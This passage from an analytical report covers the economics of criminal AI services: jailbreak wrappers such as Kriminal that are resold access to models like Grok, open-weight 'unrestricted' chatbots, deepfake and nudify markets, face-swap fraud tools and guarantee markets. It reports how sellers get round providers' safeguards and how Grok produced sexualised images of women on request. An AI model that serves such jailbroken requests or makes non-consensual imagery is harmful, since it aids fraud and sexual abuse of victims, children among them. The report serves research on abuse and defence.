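The evidence on Kriminal is more direct. This chatbot operated on the open web, where Google indexed it, and paid access started at $12.99 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). Its seller told customers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". Researchers at ThreatDown, the business arm of Malwarebytes, read the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser and found that Kriminal was such a wrapper, with its own shopfront, cryptocurrency checkout and jailbreak but everything else rented.

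Most of Kriminal AI's answers came from Grok. SC Media's *Kriminal AI service bypasses guardrails by renting legitimate AI models* says the service also used Claude, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, all through OpenRouter, a legitimate company that gives developers access to many models through one account. According to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026), the chatbot's descriptions of itself also pointed to Grok. Those descriptions are weak evidence because models often misidentify themselves, but the website's code is more reliable.

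Kriminal is harder to shut down because it uses several suppliers. Each company sees only its own part of the service, and the operator can replace a model that stops answering. But the seller has to pay for every response, and what customers get from a supposedly unrestricted product depends on how well a jailbreak works against the suppliers' latest safeguards.

### Sellers who run open-weight models

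An open-weight model removes that dependence, because its developer cannot withdraw a copy the seller has already downloaded. The security company Sophos saw this as the main attraction of Luciferus, a service it found advertised on a hacking forum on 24 August 2026. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* reports that the seller claimed to have built a model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the service actually used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

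The Qwen attribution is low-confidence and could easily be wrong. The view that Luciferus is more stable than a wrapper depends on that attribution, because if the seller were secretly renting a hosted model, Luciferus would have the same weakness as Kriminal.

Sophos tested Luciferus with a single request, asking the cheapest tier for a program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. It answered with an explanation in Russian and source code. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test shows that the service will answer an openly malicious request, but not whether the answer was any good. The service's forum advertisement listed tiers at $35, $55 and $75 a month, but the seller's website listed three differently named tiers at $22, $34.75 and $47.14.

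The most detailed information about how a criminal chatbot works comes from leaked source code. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University's AI Talent Hub examined the code for their December 2026 study of AI and cybersecurity. According to CNews' *Positive Technologies и ИТМО* (2026), they found an open-weight Mistral model that drew its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. The operator had given the model hidden instructions to act as an AI without restrictions.

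The code lacked two functions the seller had advertised: automatic port scanning, which checks a computer for network connections that an intruder might use, and viruses that rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that the rest was a retelling of public material. A customer could have got much the same from a search engine, or by downloading the model for free.

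Positive Technologies' summary of the study doesn't name the service and identifies the model only as Mistral. Vedomosti, whose reporters saw the findings, names WormGPT and Mistral-7B, a small model that runs on a good home computer. If Vedomosti is right, the operator was one of the many who have used the WormGPT name, so the result may not apply to WormGPT 4 or the 2023 original.

Overall, the wrappers gave their customers stronger models than the leaked service did. Sellers who run open-weight models have to pay for hardware, and small models are cheaper to run. These sellers could offer better models if they spent more, but a beginner would struggle to tell whether they had.

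### Why people still buy them

Beginners are the main customers, according to Oleg Skulkin of the Russian security company BI.ZONE. He told Vedomosti that a ready-made service saves them from getting around a model's safeguards or running a model themselves. Pryamukhin added that some buyers may not know about freely available models and think the chatbot is unique. He said buying can also make sense because renting access can cost less than setting up a powerful model at home.

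The product can't replace the skills these customers lack. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* looked at more advanced forum tools, which are advertised as automating an attack from start to finish. They can produce a step-by-step plan, but some of the steps don't work, and a buyer who can't interpret the output and continue the attack by hand will probably fail. Experienced offenders could cope with these faults, but they have less need for a packaged service. VoidLink's developer, for example, used an ordinary commercial programming tool.

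One recent product may have gone further. CNews' *Red Security* (2026) reports on JadePuffer, ransomware that appeared for sale on forums in July 2026. In an attack documented that month, a language model explored the victim's network, stole logins, spread to other machines and encrypted the data without a person directing each step. Red Security, the source of the account, sells security services. It found hardly any other offers of fully automated attacks among more than 700,000 forum advertisements. Unlike a chatbot, JadePuffer gives the buyer a working attack program instead of answers to questions.

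### How many people pay

The leaked service had more than 4,000 registered users, and reports put the number who paid at about 200, or at most one in twenty. Positive Technologies says that about 200 people bought access, which would include anyone who had ever paid. Vedomosti says that about 200 accounts had a paid subscription, which could mean only those paying at the time of the leak. In that case, the business would be larger, because the 200 would leave out past customers.

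Prices vary too much to estimate income reliably from these numbers. Positive Technologies found similar services on sale for $60 to $700 but didn't say what period the payment covered. Skulkin puts standard subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month and premium ones at $200 to $350, with the most expensive at $1,000 a month.

Vedomosti also cites a January 2026 count by the security company Group-IB, which found at least three sellers with more than 1,000 users and subscriptions of $30 to $200 a month. The table shows what each count implies.

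| Evidence | Customers | Price used | Implied monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT's payment addresses, 2023 | 84 payments in 54 days | Value of the coins at the time | About $6,000 |
| Leaked source code, 2026 | About 200 | $20 to $50 a month | $4,000 to $10,000, if all subscribed at once |
| Group-IB's count, January 2026 | More than 1,000, across at least three sellers | $30 to $200 a month | $30,000 to $200,000 in total, if every user paid |

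The last row is the least reliable. If Group-IB counted registered users and only one in twenty paid, the sellers' combined income would be $1,500 to $10,000 a month. All three rows leave out costs, which are highest for sellers who rent a model by the token.

The 2026 breach of a WormGPT service exposed records of about 19,000 users, which suggests that some operators have a larger audience. If the same share of those users paid as at the service whose code leaked, about 950 would be customers, and at $20 to $50 a month each they would bring in $19,000 to $47,500 a month. But that share comes from a single service, and it is unclear whether the breach and the leaked code involved the same operator. Other services have much smaller audiences. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers in November 2025, and KawaiiGPT, which is free, had just over 500 registered users, according to its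 developers.

On this evidence, a typical criminal chatbot earns only enough to support one or two people.

### Counting posts

Claims of booming demand are based mostly on counts of forum posts. At a conference in June 2026, Cynthia Kaiser of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon said posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools had risen from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that her team analysed 4,000 entries from 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five specialised markets.

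An increase of more than 3,800% in two months is weak evidence of how many people were buying. The starting number was very small, so a few busy sellers could have produced much of the increase. Kaiser herself described automated Telegram shops and sellers who repeat the same offer across several channels so that it survives if one closes. Both practices increase the number of posts without adding customers.

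Her figures also cover much more than chatbots. The team counted fake voices and faces, AI call centres, and stolen or jailbroken accounts for ordinary AI services. The accounts, priced from 10 cents, were most of what was on sale, so resold access may account for much of the apparent boom.

Red Security found slower growth. Advertisements for packaged AI services tripled between October 2025 and October 2026, reaching 34% of all posts about AI attacks and fraud. Unrestricted chatbots and models made up 40% of those packages, and WormGPT was the most advertised chatbot. The company argues that supply implies demand, but the advertisements may not reflect real supply, since many of the people who advertised WormGPT in 2023 had nothing to sell.

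Bitsight, by contrast, found that forum mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell during 2026. It counted discussion, while Red Security counted advertisements, so both could be right if sellers were advertising more to an audience that had begun to lose interest.

Use of the free chatbots in the Malla study suggests that far more people will try a malicious chatbot when it is free than will pay for one. FlowGPT published usage figures for each chatbot on its site, and the malicious ones averaged about 10,600, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. A few very popular chatbots could account for the high average, and the figures don't show how many people were just curious.

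## Who pays for sexual deepfakes and other refused sexual content?

Some customers want erotic chat or erotic pictures of fictional adults. This material is legal in many countries, and some reputable services have no general ban on it.

Other customers want sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered sexual images of real people who did not consent. Reputable services ban these, but the law varies. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits publishing them online (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, 2026). In Britain, it has also been an offence since February 2026 to create or request such an image of an adult, and a law passed that April criminalises supplying the tools (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem*, 2026).

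A third group wants child sexual abuse material. Reputable services ban it too, and making, selling or possessing it is a crime in most countries.

### Erotic chat and invented people

A customer whose usual chatbot refuses erotic role-play can pay for an app that runs on an uncensored model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 188 web applications across seven directories of AI tools, and 52 of them used uncensored models. Some of these offered erotic role-play and storytelling, and others offered unrestricted chat or help with hacking. It also found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums, where erotic role-play was one of the main uses.

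One cited example of a profitable app is Muah.AI, which reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 paid, the app would take in about $280,000 a month, but not all of them do, and the user count is second-hand. If half paid, monthly revenue would be about $140,000. If one in twenty paid, as at the criminal chatbot whose code leaked, it would be about $14,000, still more than that chatbot probably earned.

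People who want pictures often pay for a tool instead of the pictures. Civitai, a site for sharing image models and their output, had about 3 million registered users in November 2024. Its "bounty" system lets users offer rewards for pictures or models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA, a small add-on that adjusts an image model to produce a particular person, style or subject. The buyer can reuse a LoRA, and other people can download it.

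Adult requests made up 48% of all bounties, and by September 2024 they were more than half of each week's total. The adult category also includes graphic violence, so the sexual share is somewhat lower. These bounties paid $6.00 on average and about $13,800 in total, or less than $1,000 a month across the whole site. Ghosh and colleagues call this a lower bound because some users arranged further payments in the comments. Even if the true total were several times higher, it would be tiny for a site with 12 to 13 million monthly visitors.

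Some buyers appear to be businesses. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made adult content on a large, mainstream freelancing site. About three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. More than half of the sellers aimed their work at OnlyFans, where people sell adult material to subscribers, so many of their customers probably planned to resell what they bought. 82.8% of the offers had features that could also produce deepfakes, though the work could involve only invented people.

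### Commissioned deepfakes

Before general image models became widely available, someone who wanted a sexual deepfake of a particular person usually needed technical skill or had to pay someone who had it. The best-known place to hire someone was MrDeepFakes, a free video site with a forum where buyers posted requests. It opened in 2018 and closed in May 2025.

For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the MrDeepFakes site's public pages in late 2023. The site held almost 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views, but the researchers found only 830 paid requests, from 707 buyers. Nearly all of the site's audience watched existing videos and commissioned nothing, at least in public.

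Prices came up in only 58 relevant posts. They averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500, and a moderator warned buyers that offers of $10 to $50 could not deliver good quality. If all 830 requests had led to a sale at the average price, sellers would have earned about $73,000. The real trade could have been larger, because more than 90% of buyers posted only one public request and some may have gone back to the same seller privately.

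Han and colleagues also found 292 Bitcoin addresses where video makers accepted donations. A fifth of these had received at least $1,000 since the owner's account opened, but the researchers could not tell which payments were related to deepfakes.

A few sellers did most of the visible business. About 228 users had responded to requests, paid or free, and one had answered 531 requests. Sellers used their videos on the free site as advertisements, and a quarter of the video descriptions gave contact details or invited private messages.

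Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied a forum with a larger deepfake community than MrDeepFakes. Its deepfake section had more than 12,000 contributors, while 1,880 people had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes.

On Civitai, 323 of the bounties asked for images or models of real people, and 289 of these targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, though Ghosh and colleagues still found some afterwards. A request that looks innocent can also produce a tool with sexual uses. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of downloadable models of identifiable people, suggests that some developers hide a sexual purpose to stay within a site's rules.

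Free downloads far outnumber paid requests. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, 96% of them depicting women, with close to 15 million downloads since November 2022. Some of those downloads were for harmless purposes, but anyone who used one for a sexual deepfake did not need to pay a maker.

### How a nudify business works

A nudify app turns an uploaded photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, using an image model to replace the clothes with an invented body. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 such websites in August 2024 and found an average price of $0.64 per picture. That is less than 1% of the average price of a commissioned video on MrDeepFakes, though a single picture is a much simpler product.

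Operators typically build these tools on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, so they don't need to develop their own. They don't need to run a model either, because several of the sites in Gibson and colleagues' study sold access to their own systems. A buyer could open a new nudify site with its own name, design and prices while the original site generated the images, the same arrangement as a wrapper around someone else's chatbot.

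Customers reach the model through a website or a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites and at least 36 Telegram bots. Most offer one to five free pictures and then charge for credits or a subscription. Credit bundles generally cost $9.99 to $49.99, and subscriptions $9.99 to $19.99 a month.

The institute traced how people reached the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026. Just over half of the visits were direct, which suggests that many visitors already knew the address. A quarter came from unpaid search results and 16% from links on other websites. Social media accounted for less than 4%, and display advertising for less than 3%. Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned nudify tools on the first page of results, while six leading chatbots refused to list any.

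The small share for advertising may reflect which sites the institute measured. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, according to its investigation *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. But Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that these ads typically promote smaller services, with tens of thousands of visits a month.

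Many sites also pay affiliates a commission for bringing in customers. Gibson and colleagues found rates of up to 50%. Some sites put their brand or a referral link on the pictures, so customers advertise the site when they share them.

Collecting payment is harder for these sites because card companies and banks may cut off a business that sells this material. Many sites display the names of familiar payment companies, but the institute did not confirm that those companies were processing payments. When it examined 28 sites more closely, it found card payments routed through cryptocurrency intermediaries. At least four accepted Telegram's own currency, which users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site with more than a million monthly visits recruited people to collect customers' money through the recruits' personal payment accounts and advertised earnings of $1,000 to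 $5,000 a month.

Payment companies know about the problem in general. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that 47 state attorneys general wrote to six of them in 2025, asking them to find and remove such sellers.

Many of these sites rely on a few ordinary companies. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, served 104 of the institute's 181 sites. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an earlier investigation by Lakatos for Indicator, reviewed 85 sites and found that 62 used services from Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The institute saw no sign that the infrastructure companies knew what their services supported.

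There are fewer businesses than websites. The institute found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, based on identical icons. Running several sites lets an operator appeal to different customers and stay in business if one goes offline.

### Visits and revenue

The published traffic figures differ mainly because researchers count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
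|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | Visits to ten leading nudify sites | More than 10 million in the month |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, December 2025 to February 2026 | Visits to the ten busiest sites in its sample | 161 million in three months |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, December 2025 to March 2026 | Unique visitors to 181 sites | 40.1 million a month |

The institute's ten sites received about 54 million visits a month, roughly five times as many as Indicator's ten, most likely because the institute used a broader definition. It included face-swap tools, general picture and video editors, and programs for changing clothes in fashion photographs if they lacked safeguards against sexual use. Many visitors to those sites may have wanted ordinary edits.

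The 40.1 million figure is also a poor estimate of how many people use these tools. It adds up each site's visitors, so someone who visited five sites is counted five times. It also leaves out Telegram bots, phone apps and local models, so it could miss many users.

These counts don't establish how fast the market is growing, because each used a different set of sites. The network-analysis company Graphika found 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in one month of 2023, according to the institute. The institute's earlier study found 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. Indicator followed its ten leading sites over time and found that visits had grown by 4% in six months. This is better evidence, and it suggests much slower growth.

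Lakatos concluded that the 85 sites make millions of dollars. Any total depends heavily on the share of visitors who pay. Assuming 1% of the 10 million monthly visits to Indicator's ten sites ended in a $10 purchase, the ten sites together would take in $1 million a month. Assuming only 0.1% did, they would take in $100,000.

One service says its affiliate programme has paid out more than $2.6 million, at rates of up to 40% of revenue. If that is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales, and sales to customers who came without a referral would add to that. The service has a reason to exaggerate, because the claim helps it recruit affiliates. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* reports a claim of the same size from a prominent service, but Graphika could not verify it.

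The largest published revenue figure is for phone apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could digitally undress women. Together they had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, or about 17 cents per download, according to the institute's summary. These figures cover all uses of the apps, and a general photo editor can make most of its money from harmless pictures, so $117 million is a very generous upper limit on what the apps earned from fake nudes.

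The evidence supports an estimate of millions of dollars a year in revenue for nudify websites, but not a precise total. Operators keep only part of this revenue because they pay for affiliates, advertisements, computing and payment intermediaries. An operator who gives an affiliate half of a $10 purchase has $5 left before other costs.

### What the customers want

The buyers on MrDeepFakes mostly wanted celebrities. The videos mainly showed women actors and musicians, though hundreds of the people depicted had little or no public following. Han and colleagues read a random sample of 263 paid requests. In nearly a quarter, the buyer openly connected the request to their sexual pleasure. Some buyers wanted to humble or punish the woman depicted. In 7% of requests, the buyer presented the video as a contribution to the community, and a few described the makers as artists.

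Cheaper tools have widened the range of targets. If a service needs only one photograph, its customers can target a classmate or colleague as easily as a film star. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) analysed sexual AI images on the anonymous forum 4chan and found that non-celebrities made up about 56% of the targets, and 60% in videos. Its sample came from one forum, so the proportion may differ among nudify customers.

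On 4chan, many users get these images for free. They post a photograph and ask for an altered version, and other members make one with open-weight models on their own computers. The institute found that the makers win praise and status on the forum, and some said that was why they did it. Others posted links where people could pay them. Commercial sites therefore compete with volunteers as well as with each other, though using a site is quicker and more private than posting a public request.

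Posters sometimes said they wanted to embarrass an acquaintance, take revenge or damage a woman's career. Customers with these motives may care little about picture quality, because the harm comes from other people seeing the picture.

Nudify sites advertise mainly to men. Gibson and colleagues found that 19 of the 20 sites they studied focused on undressing women or on the female body. None checked whether the person in the photograph had consented.

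### The Grok scandal

Around the turn of 2026, a large provider supplied this material itself. Users of the social network X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to alter her clothes or appearance, and Grok would post the result. They didn't need a specialist site and at first didn't have to pay. Grok's maker restricted the image tools to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January.

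The institute counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them posted between late December and 11 January. The count covers requests rather than finished pictures, and some were for changes that were humiliating but not sexual. Publicity may have encouraged people to make these requests, since news coverage of sexual deepfakes in the institute's sample was more than five times as high in January as in December.

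Requests for this free service continued after Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them. The institute found more than 33,000 in February and more than 15,000 in March. The decline suggests that many people gave up, at least on X.

It is much less clear whether they went elsewhere. The institute published average traffic to nudify sites from December to March, so its figures can't show whether traffic changed after the January restrictions. Indicator's comparison of its ten sites ended in October, before the scandal. The closest evidence is that after MrDeepFakes closed, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found more posts and requests on three other forums. But those users already belonged to communities devoted to sexual material, and many of Grok's users may have been less committed.

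Some of the demand also depended on X itself. People often made these requests underneath a woman's own posts, where she and her followers would see the result. A private nudify site can produce the picture but doesn't provide that audience, so someone who mainly wanted to humiliate a woman in public would have had to post it themselves, and some may not have bothered.

The case is weak evidence of how much people would pay. Users made hundreds of thousands of requests when the service was free or part of an existing subscription, and the institute's figures don't show how many subscribed to X to make these requests.

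### Children as victims and as customers

A nudify app produces child sexual abuse material whenever the person in the photograph is under 18. A teenager who uses one on a classmate may see it as a cruel joke, but the result is the same kind of material that adult offenders seek out. The sites do little to prevent this. Of the 20 that Gibson and colleagues studied, seven had a rule that the person pictured should be an adult, and all seven put it in their terms of service, where few customers would see it.

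Children can also use the sites easily. The institute found 163 nudify sites accessible from Britain in April 2026. Only two verified that users were adults, 61 asked users to click a button to confirm their age, and the other 100 did not ask.

Surveys suggest that many children have been victims of sexual deepfakes. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, found that 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. The same page cites an estimate by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, of as many as 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries. Lakatos reports that one in five young people in Spain told Save the Children they had been victims before they turned 18.

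The Spanish figure is more than three times the American one. The surveys covered different age groups and may have worded their questions differently, so they don't prove that the abuse is more common in Spain. Some victims never learn that a picture exists, so any survey of this kind would undercount them.

These figures can't be used to estimate the number of customers, because one boy can make pictures of every girl in his class and may use free credits to do it. A survey asking people whether they had used or paid for a nudify app would measure the market better than another survey of victims.

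There is even less evidence about adults who deliberately seek sexual material involving children. Lin, Li and colleagues found that some of the erotic role-play produced with uncensored models involved children, and Permiso recorded similar requests among legal ones in its 2024 experiment with a stolen key. Neither study separated spending on this material from spending on other role-play, and the estimate of Muah.AI's revenue covers the whole service.

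Offenders who can run an image model themselves have little reason to pay a seller, and a local model leaves no payment record. The amount of AI-made abuse material could therefore grow quickly without much growth in sales. Ciancaglini and Sancho report a significant increase in such material, which they attribute partly to simple apps that have replaced the need for technical skill. They also warn that police now have to tell artificial images from photographs of real children who need to be rescued.

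Other criminals use fake nudes for sextortion, threatening to publish sexual images unless the victim meets their demands. Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that an offender no longer needs a real intimate picture and can make a fake from an ordinary social media photo, and they consider teenagers who are active online among the newly vulnerable. When the offender demands money, the victim pays most of the money involved, while the nudify app may earn less than a dollar from the picture.

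## How do fraudsters buy fake faces and voices?

Many frauds need a fake face or voice that works during a conversation, whereas a nudify app only has to produce a picture. Fraudsters can buy software that changes their face during a video call or copies another person's voice. They can also buy forged documents and selfies that get past the identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Much of the evidence concerns criminal groups in South-East Asia that run fraud on an industrial scale.

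### What the tools do

Live face-swapping software replaces the face in every frame of a webcam's video and passes the result to the calling app as if it came from an ordinary camera. This is useful in romance fraud, where the scammer has usually been writing to the victim under someone else's photograph and would give himself away by appearing on video. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes one such call, in which a man with a greying beard tells an elderly woman that she is more beautiful than her photo. According to *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, scam groups used to hire human stand-ins for these calls but now increasingly use face-swaps and cloned voices.

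Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. A fraudster can use it to pose as the victim's relative or employer on the phone, or to give a swapped face a matching voice.

Fraudsters also use forged identities to open accounts where they can receive and cash out the money. Exchanges ask new customers for identity documents and often for a liveness check, a selfie or short video meant to prove that a real person is present. TRM Labs found sellers offering AI-made passports, proofs of address and even lawyers' letters, as well as face-swaps for the liveness check. Some criminals use the same services later to pass a new check after an exchange has frozen their money.

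The price depends on how good the fake has to be. TRM Labs found one vendor charging about $500 for a model of a single face and about $3,000 for a one-year deepfake package. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* says a deepfake attack on an identity check costs about $20, takes 30 minutes and beats standard liveness checks 58% of the time. At that rate, each success would cost about $34. This is a rough guide at best, since the success rate must vary widely between exchanges, but it suggests that fooling an automatic check once is much cheaper than keeping up a false face for weeks.

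### Why the buyers are organised

The South-East Asian scam industry grew out of casinos. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) explains that Chinese criminal groups lost workers and customers when China recalled many of its citizens after the pandemic began. The groups turned empty hotels and casinos into online fraud compounds and replaced the workers with human trafficking victims. The United Nations estimates that the compounds hold hundreds of thousands of people from more than 50 countries, according to Fortune (2025).

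Their main business is "pig butchering", in which a scammer wins a victim's trust over weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. A compound can spread the cost of a face-swap over many such conversations. It can also supply the powerful computer, the lighting and a worker whose face is the right shape. Some compounds also build sets with flags and uniforms so that victims believe they are talking to the police.

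A lone fraudster can buy the same software, but would need to earn back the price from far fewer victims.

### Haotian AI

Haotian AI sells live face-swapping software, mainly to Chinese-speaking scammers. The best account of it is 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, for which a reporter bought the product. The Vietnamese anti-scam group Chongluadao supplied some of the evidence and published a translation, *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026).

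The reporter wrote to the company on Telegram and waited weeks for a serious answer. Staff first asked for screenshots proving that he had a suitable computer, in effect a gaming machine with a high-end graphics card. They then opened a private chat group for him with a technician, who took remote control of the computer, installed everything in a few minutes, and switched off several security features, including the firewall. The reporter had expected something like this and had borrowed the computer from GetReal Security.

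After a free one-day trial with ready-made faces, he paid $1,998 for a year's use and $498 for a model of his own face, both in Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. He sent in a few selfies, and the model was ready the same day. A support group then explained how to use it with WhatsApp and Zoom. One of the screenshots the staff sent as a guide showed a video call with the Washington police logo.

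The product worked unevenly. When a man of a different build tried the reporter's face in a dim hotel room, the result was terrible. It was much better on a colleague with a more similar face. The swap held up when he pinched his cheek and covered an eye, though spread fingers distorted the picture. The company's staff admitted that the swap fails if the two faces differ too much in shape. Automatic detection may do worse than a careful viewer. In a 2025 study, the detector Xception correctly classified about 89% of the control samples but judged nearly all of Haotian AI's fakes to be genuine.

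GetReal's analyst found common open-source components in the files, including a face-swapping model that the company InsightFace had released for research only. Haotian AI's customers are therefore running a local model, so no AI provider can stop them. A buyer with technical skill could build something similar for free, and Chongluadao says some compounds do use free tools or write their own. Haotian AI adds installation, custom faces and technical support.

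404 Media gave the payment address to Chainalysis, another crypto-tracing company, which found that the wallet had received more than $253,000 since 6 January 2026. Chainalysis traced more than $4 million since October 2023 across all the Haotian AI wallets it knew of. Over roughly 30 months, that comes to about $130,000 a month, more than 20 times what WormGPT took in 2023. The total excludes any wallets Chainalysis hasn't found and may include transfers that weren't sales. It is also revenue before the cost of what must be a sizeable support staff.

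The number of customers is harder to work out because reported prices vary. At $2,496 for the software and one face, $4 million would be about 1,600 purchases. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, an earlier article by a fraud specialist, gave prices from $1,200 to $9,900, which would put the number between about 400 and 3,300.

404 Media found three products similar to Haotian AI, one at about the same price. Frank on Fraud's *Pig Butchering Soars 40% As Scammers Turn To AI* reports face-changing packages at $200 to $1,900.

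These sellers' legal position is less clear than their customers'. Erin West, a former American prosecutor, told 404 Media that the technology itself isn't the crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that the seller knew what the customers were doing or deliberately ignored it. Haotian AI's advertising would help such a case. Frank on Fraud quotes one advertisement that offers a beautiful girl's face as the solution for customers whose chats lack authenticity and trust.

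### Guarantee markets

Sellers of scam tools often advertise on guarantee markets, which are networks of Chinese-language Telegram groups where thousands of merchants sell stolen data, software, accounts and money laundering services. These markets exist largely to protect buyers from being cheated, as happened to researchers who paid for WormGPT, received nothing and had nobody to complain to.

The market acts as a middleman. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary by Tom Robinson of the crypto-tracing company Elliptic, explains that each merchant pays a deposit, which the market can use to compensate buyers who don't get what they paid for. The markets also offer escrow, holding the buyer's payment until the merchant delivers, and PYMNTS mentions bots that help run the system. Buyers leave ratings and reviews, so cheating can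 damage a merchant's reputation.

A deposit protects a customer who receives nothing, but it helps less if the software works badly, and everyone still has to trust the people who run the market. Sellers can also build trust without a guarantee. For example, 404 Media paid Haotian AI directly after seeing the software in a live demonstration and a free trial.

The largest of these markets was Huione Guarantee, part of a Cambodian business group. It opened in 2021 and handled at least $31 billion before it closed in 2025, more than 25 times as much as the drug markets Silk Road and AlphaBay combined, according to Elliptic. Most writing about the AI trade on these markets concerns Huione. Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* describes face and voice tools sold there, some of which listed computer parts under American export sanctions as requirements.

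Closing one market has mostly sent its merchants to another. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to cut Huione off from the American financial system, and Telegram banned thousands of Huione's channels. Huione then encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, which it partly owned. Tudou handled another $14.6 billion before closing in early 2026 under pressure from the Chinese police. Telegram banned Xinbi Guarantee at the same time as Huione, but Xinbi opened new channels. By the time of Robinson's article it had more than half a million users and handled $35 million a day, even though Britain had sanctioned it in March. Telegram told critics that it no longer prohibits guarantee markets, because they help Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad.

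### Losses, takings and sellers' revenue

Four sums are easily confused in reports on AI fraud: what victims lose, what fraudsters receive, what AI sellers earn and market turnover. Huione's $31 billion turnover included a great deal of money laundering, in which the payments are scammers' takings being moved elsewhere, so it is a poor measure of spending on software.

Most of the figures come from companies that trace cryptocurrency. Public blockchains show payments but not the owners' names, so the companies start from an address they can identify, perhaps because a victim reported it or a researcher bought something from its owner. They then look for other addresses that seem to belong to the same people and add up the payments. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, Burns Koven (2026), who heads cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee that the company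 had traced at least $14 billion to scams in 2025 and expected the total to pass $17 billion as it identified more addresses. TRM Labs identified $35 billion for the same year. Two firms using the same public records can differ by a factor of two, depending on which addresses they attribute to scammers. Like the security companies, both have a commercial reason to present the problem as large.

Almost the only total for AI sellers is older, from 2024. Crowdfund Insider's *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Reportedly Surged in 2024* (2025) reports a Chainalysis finding that AI sellers on Huione and similar markets took in $18 million that year. All sellers of scam technology on Huione took in $375.9 million that year, according to Channel Post MEA's *Pig Butchering Scams Surge 40% in 2024*.

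| Sum | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' losses to online scams worldwide, 2025 | $442 billion | Estimate quoted by RUSI without a method |
| American victims' losses to pig butchering, 2025 | $7.2 billion | Reports to the FBI, cited by TRM Labs |
| Scammers' takings in cryptocurrency, 2025 | $14 billion to $35 billion | Tracing by Chainalysis and TRM Labs |
| Scam-technology sellers' revenue on Huione, 2024 | $375.9 million | Tracing by Chainalysis |
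| AI sellers' revenue on Huione and similar markets, 2024 | $18 million | Tracing by Chainalysis |

Burns Koven says that scammers have received more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the past five years. So for every $1,000 scammers took in 2024, AI sellers on these markets received at most $1.50. That $18 million equals about half a day of Xinbi's current transactions.

The true figure for AI spending must be higher, since Chainalysis can't see tools that scammers bought with a bank card, and it won't have found every seller's wallet. Even ten times the measured amount would be only 1.5% of the takings. Free software partly explains why the share is so small, because it limits what a seller can charge for something a competent buyer could build.

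Chainalysis estimated that AI vendors' revenue rose 1,900% between 2021 and 2024, which would mean that it was about $900,000 in 2021.

### Does AI make scams more profitable?

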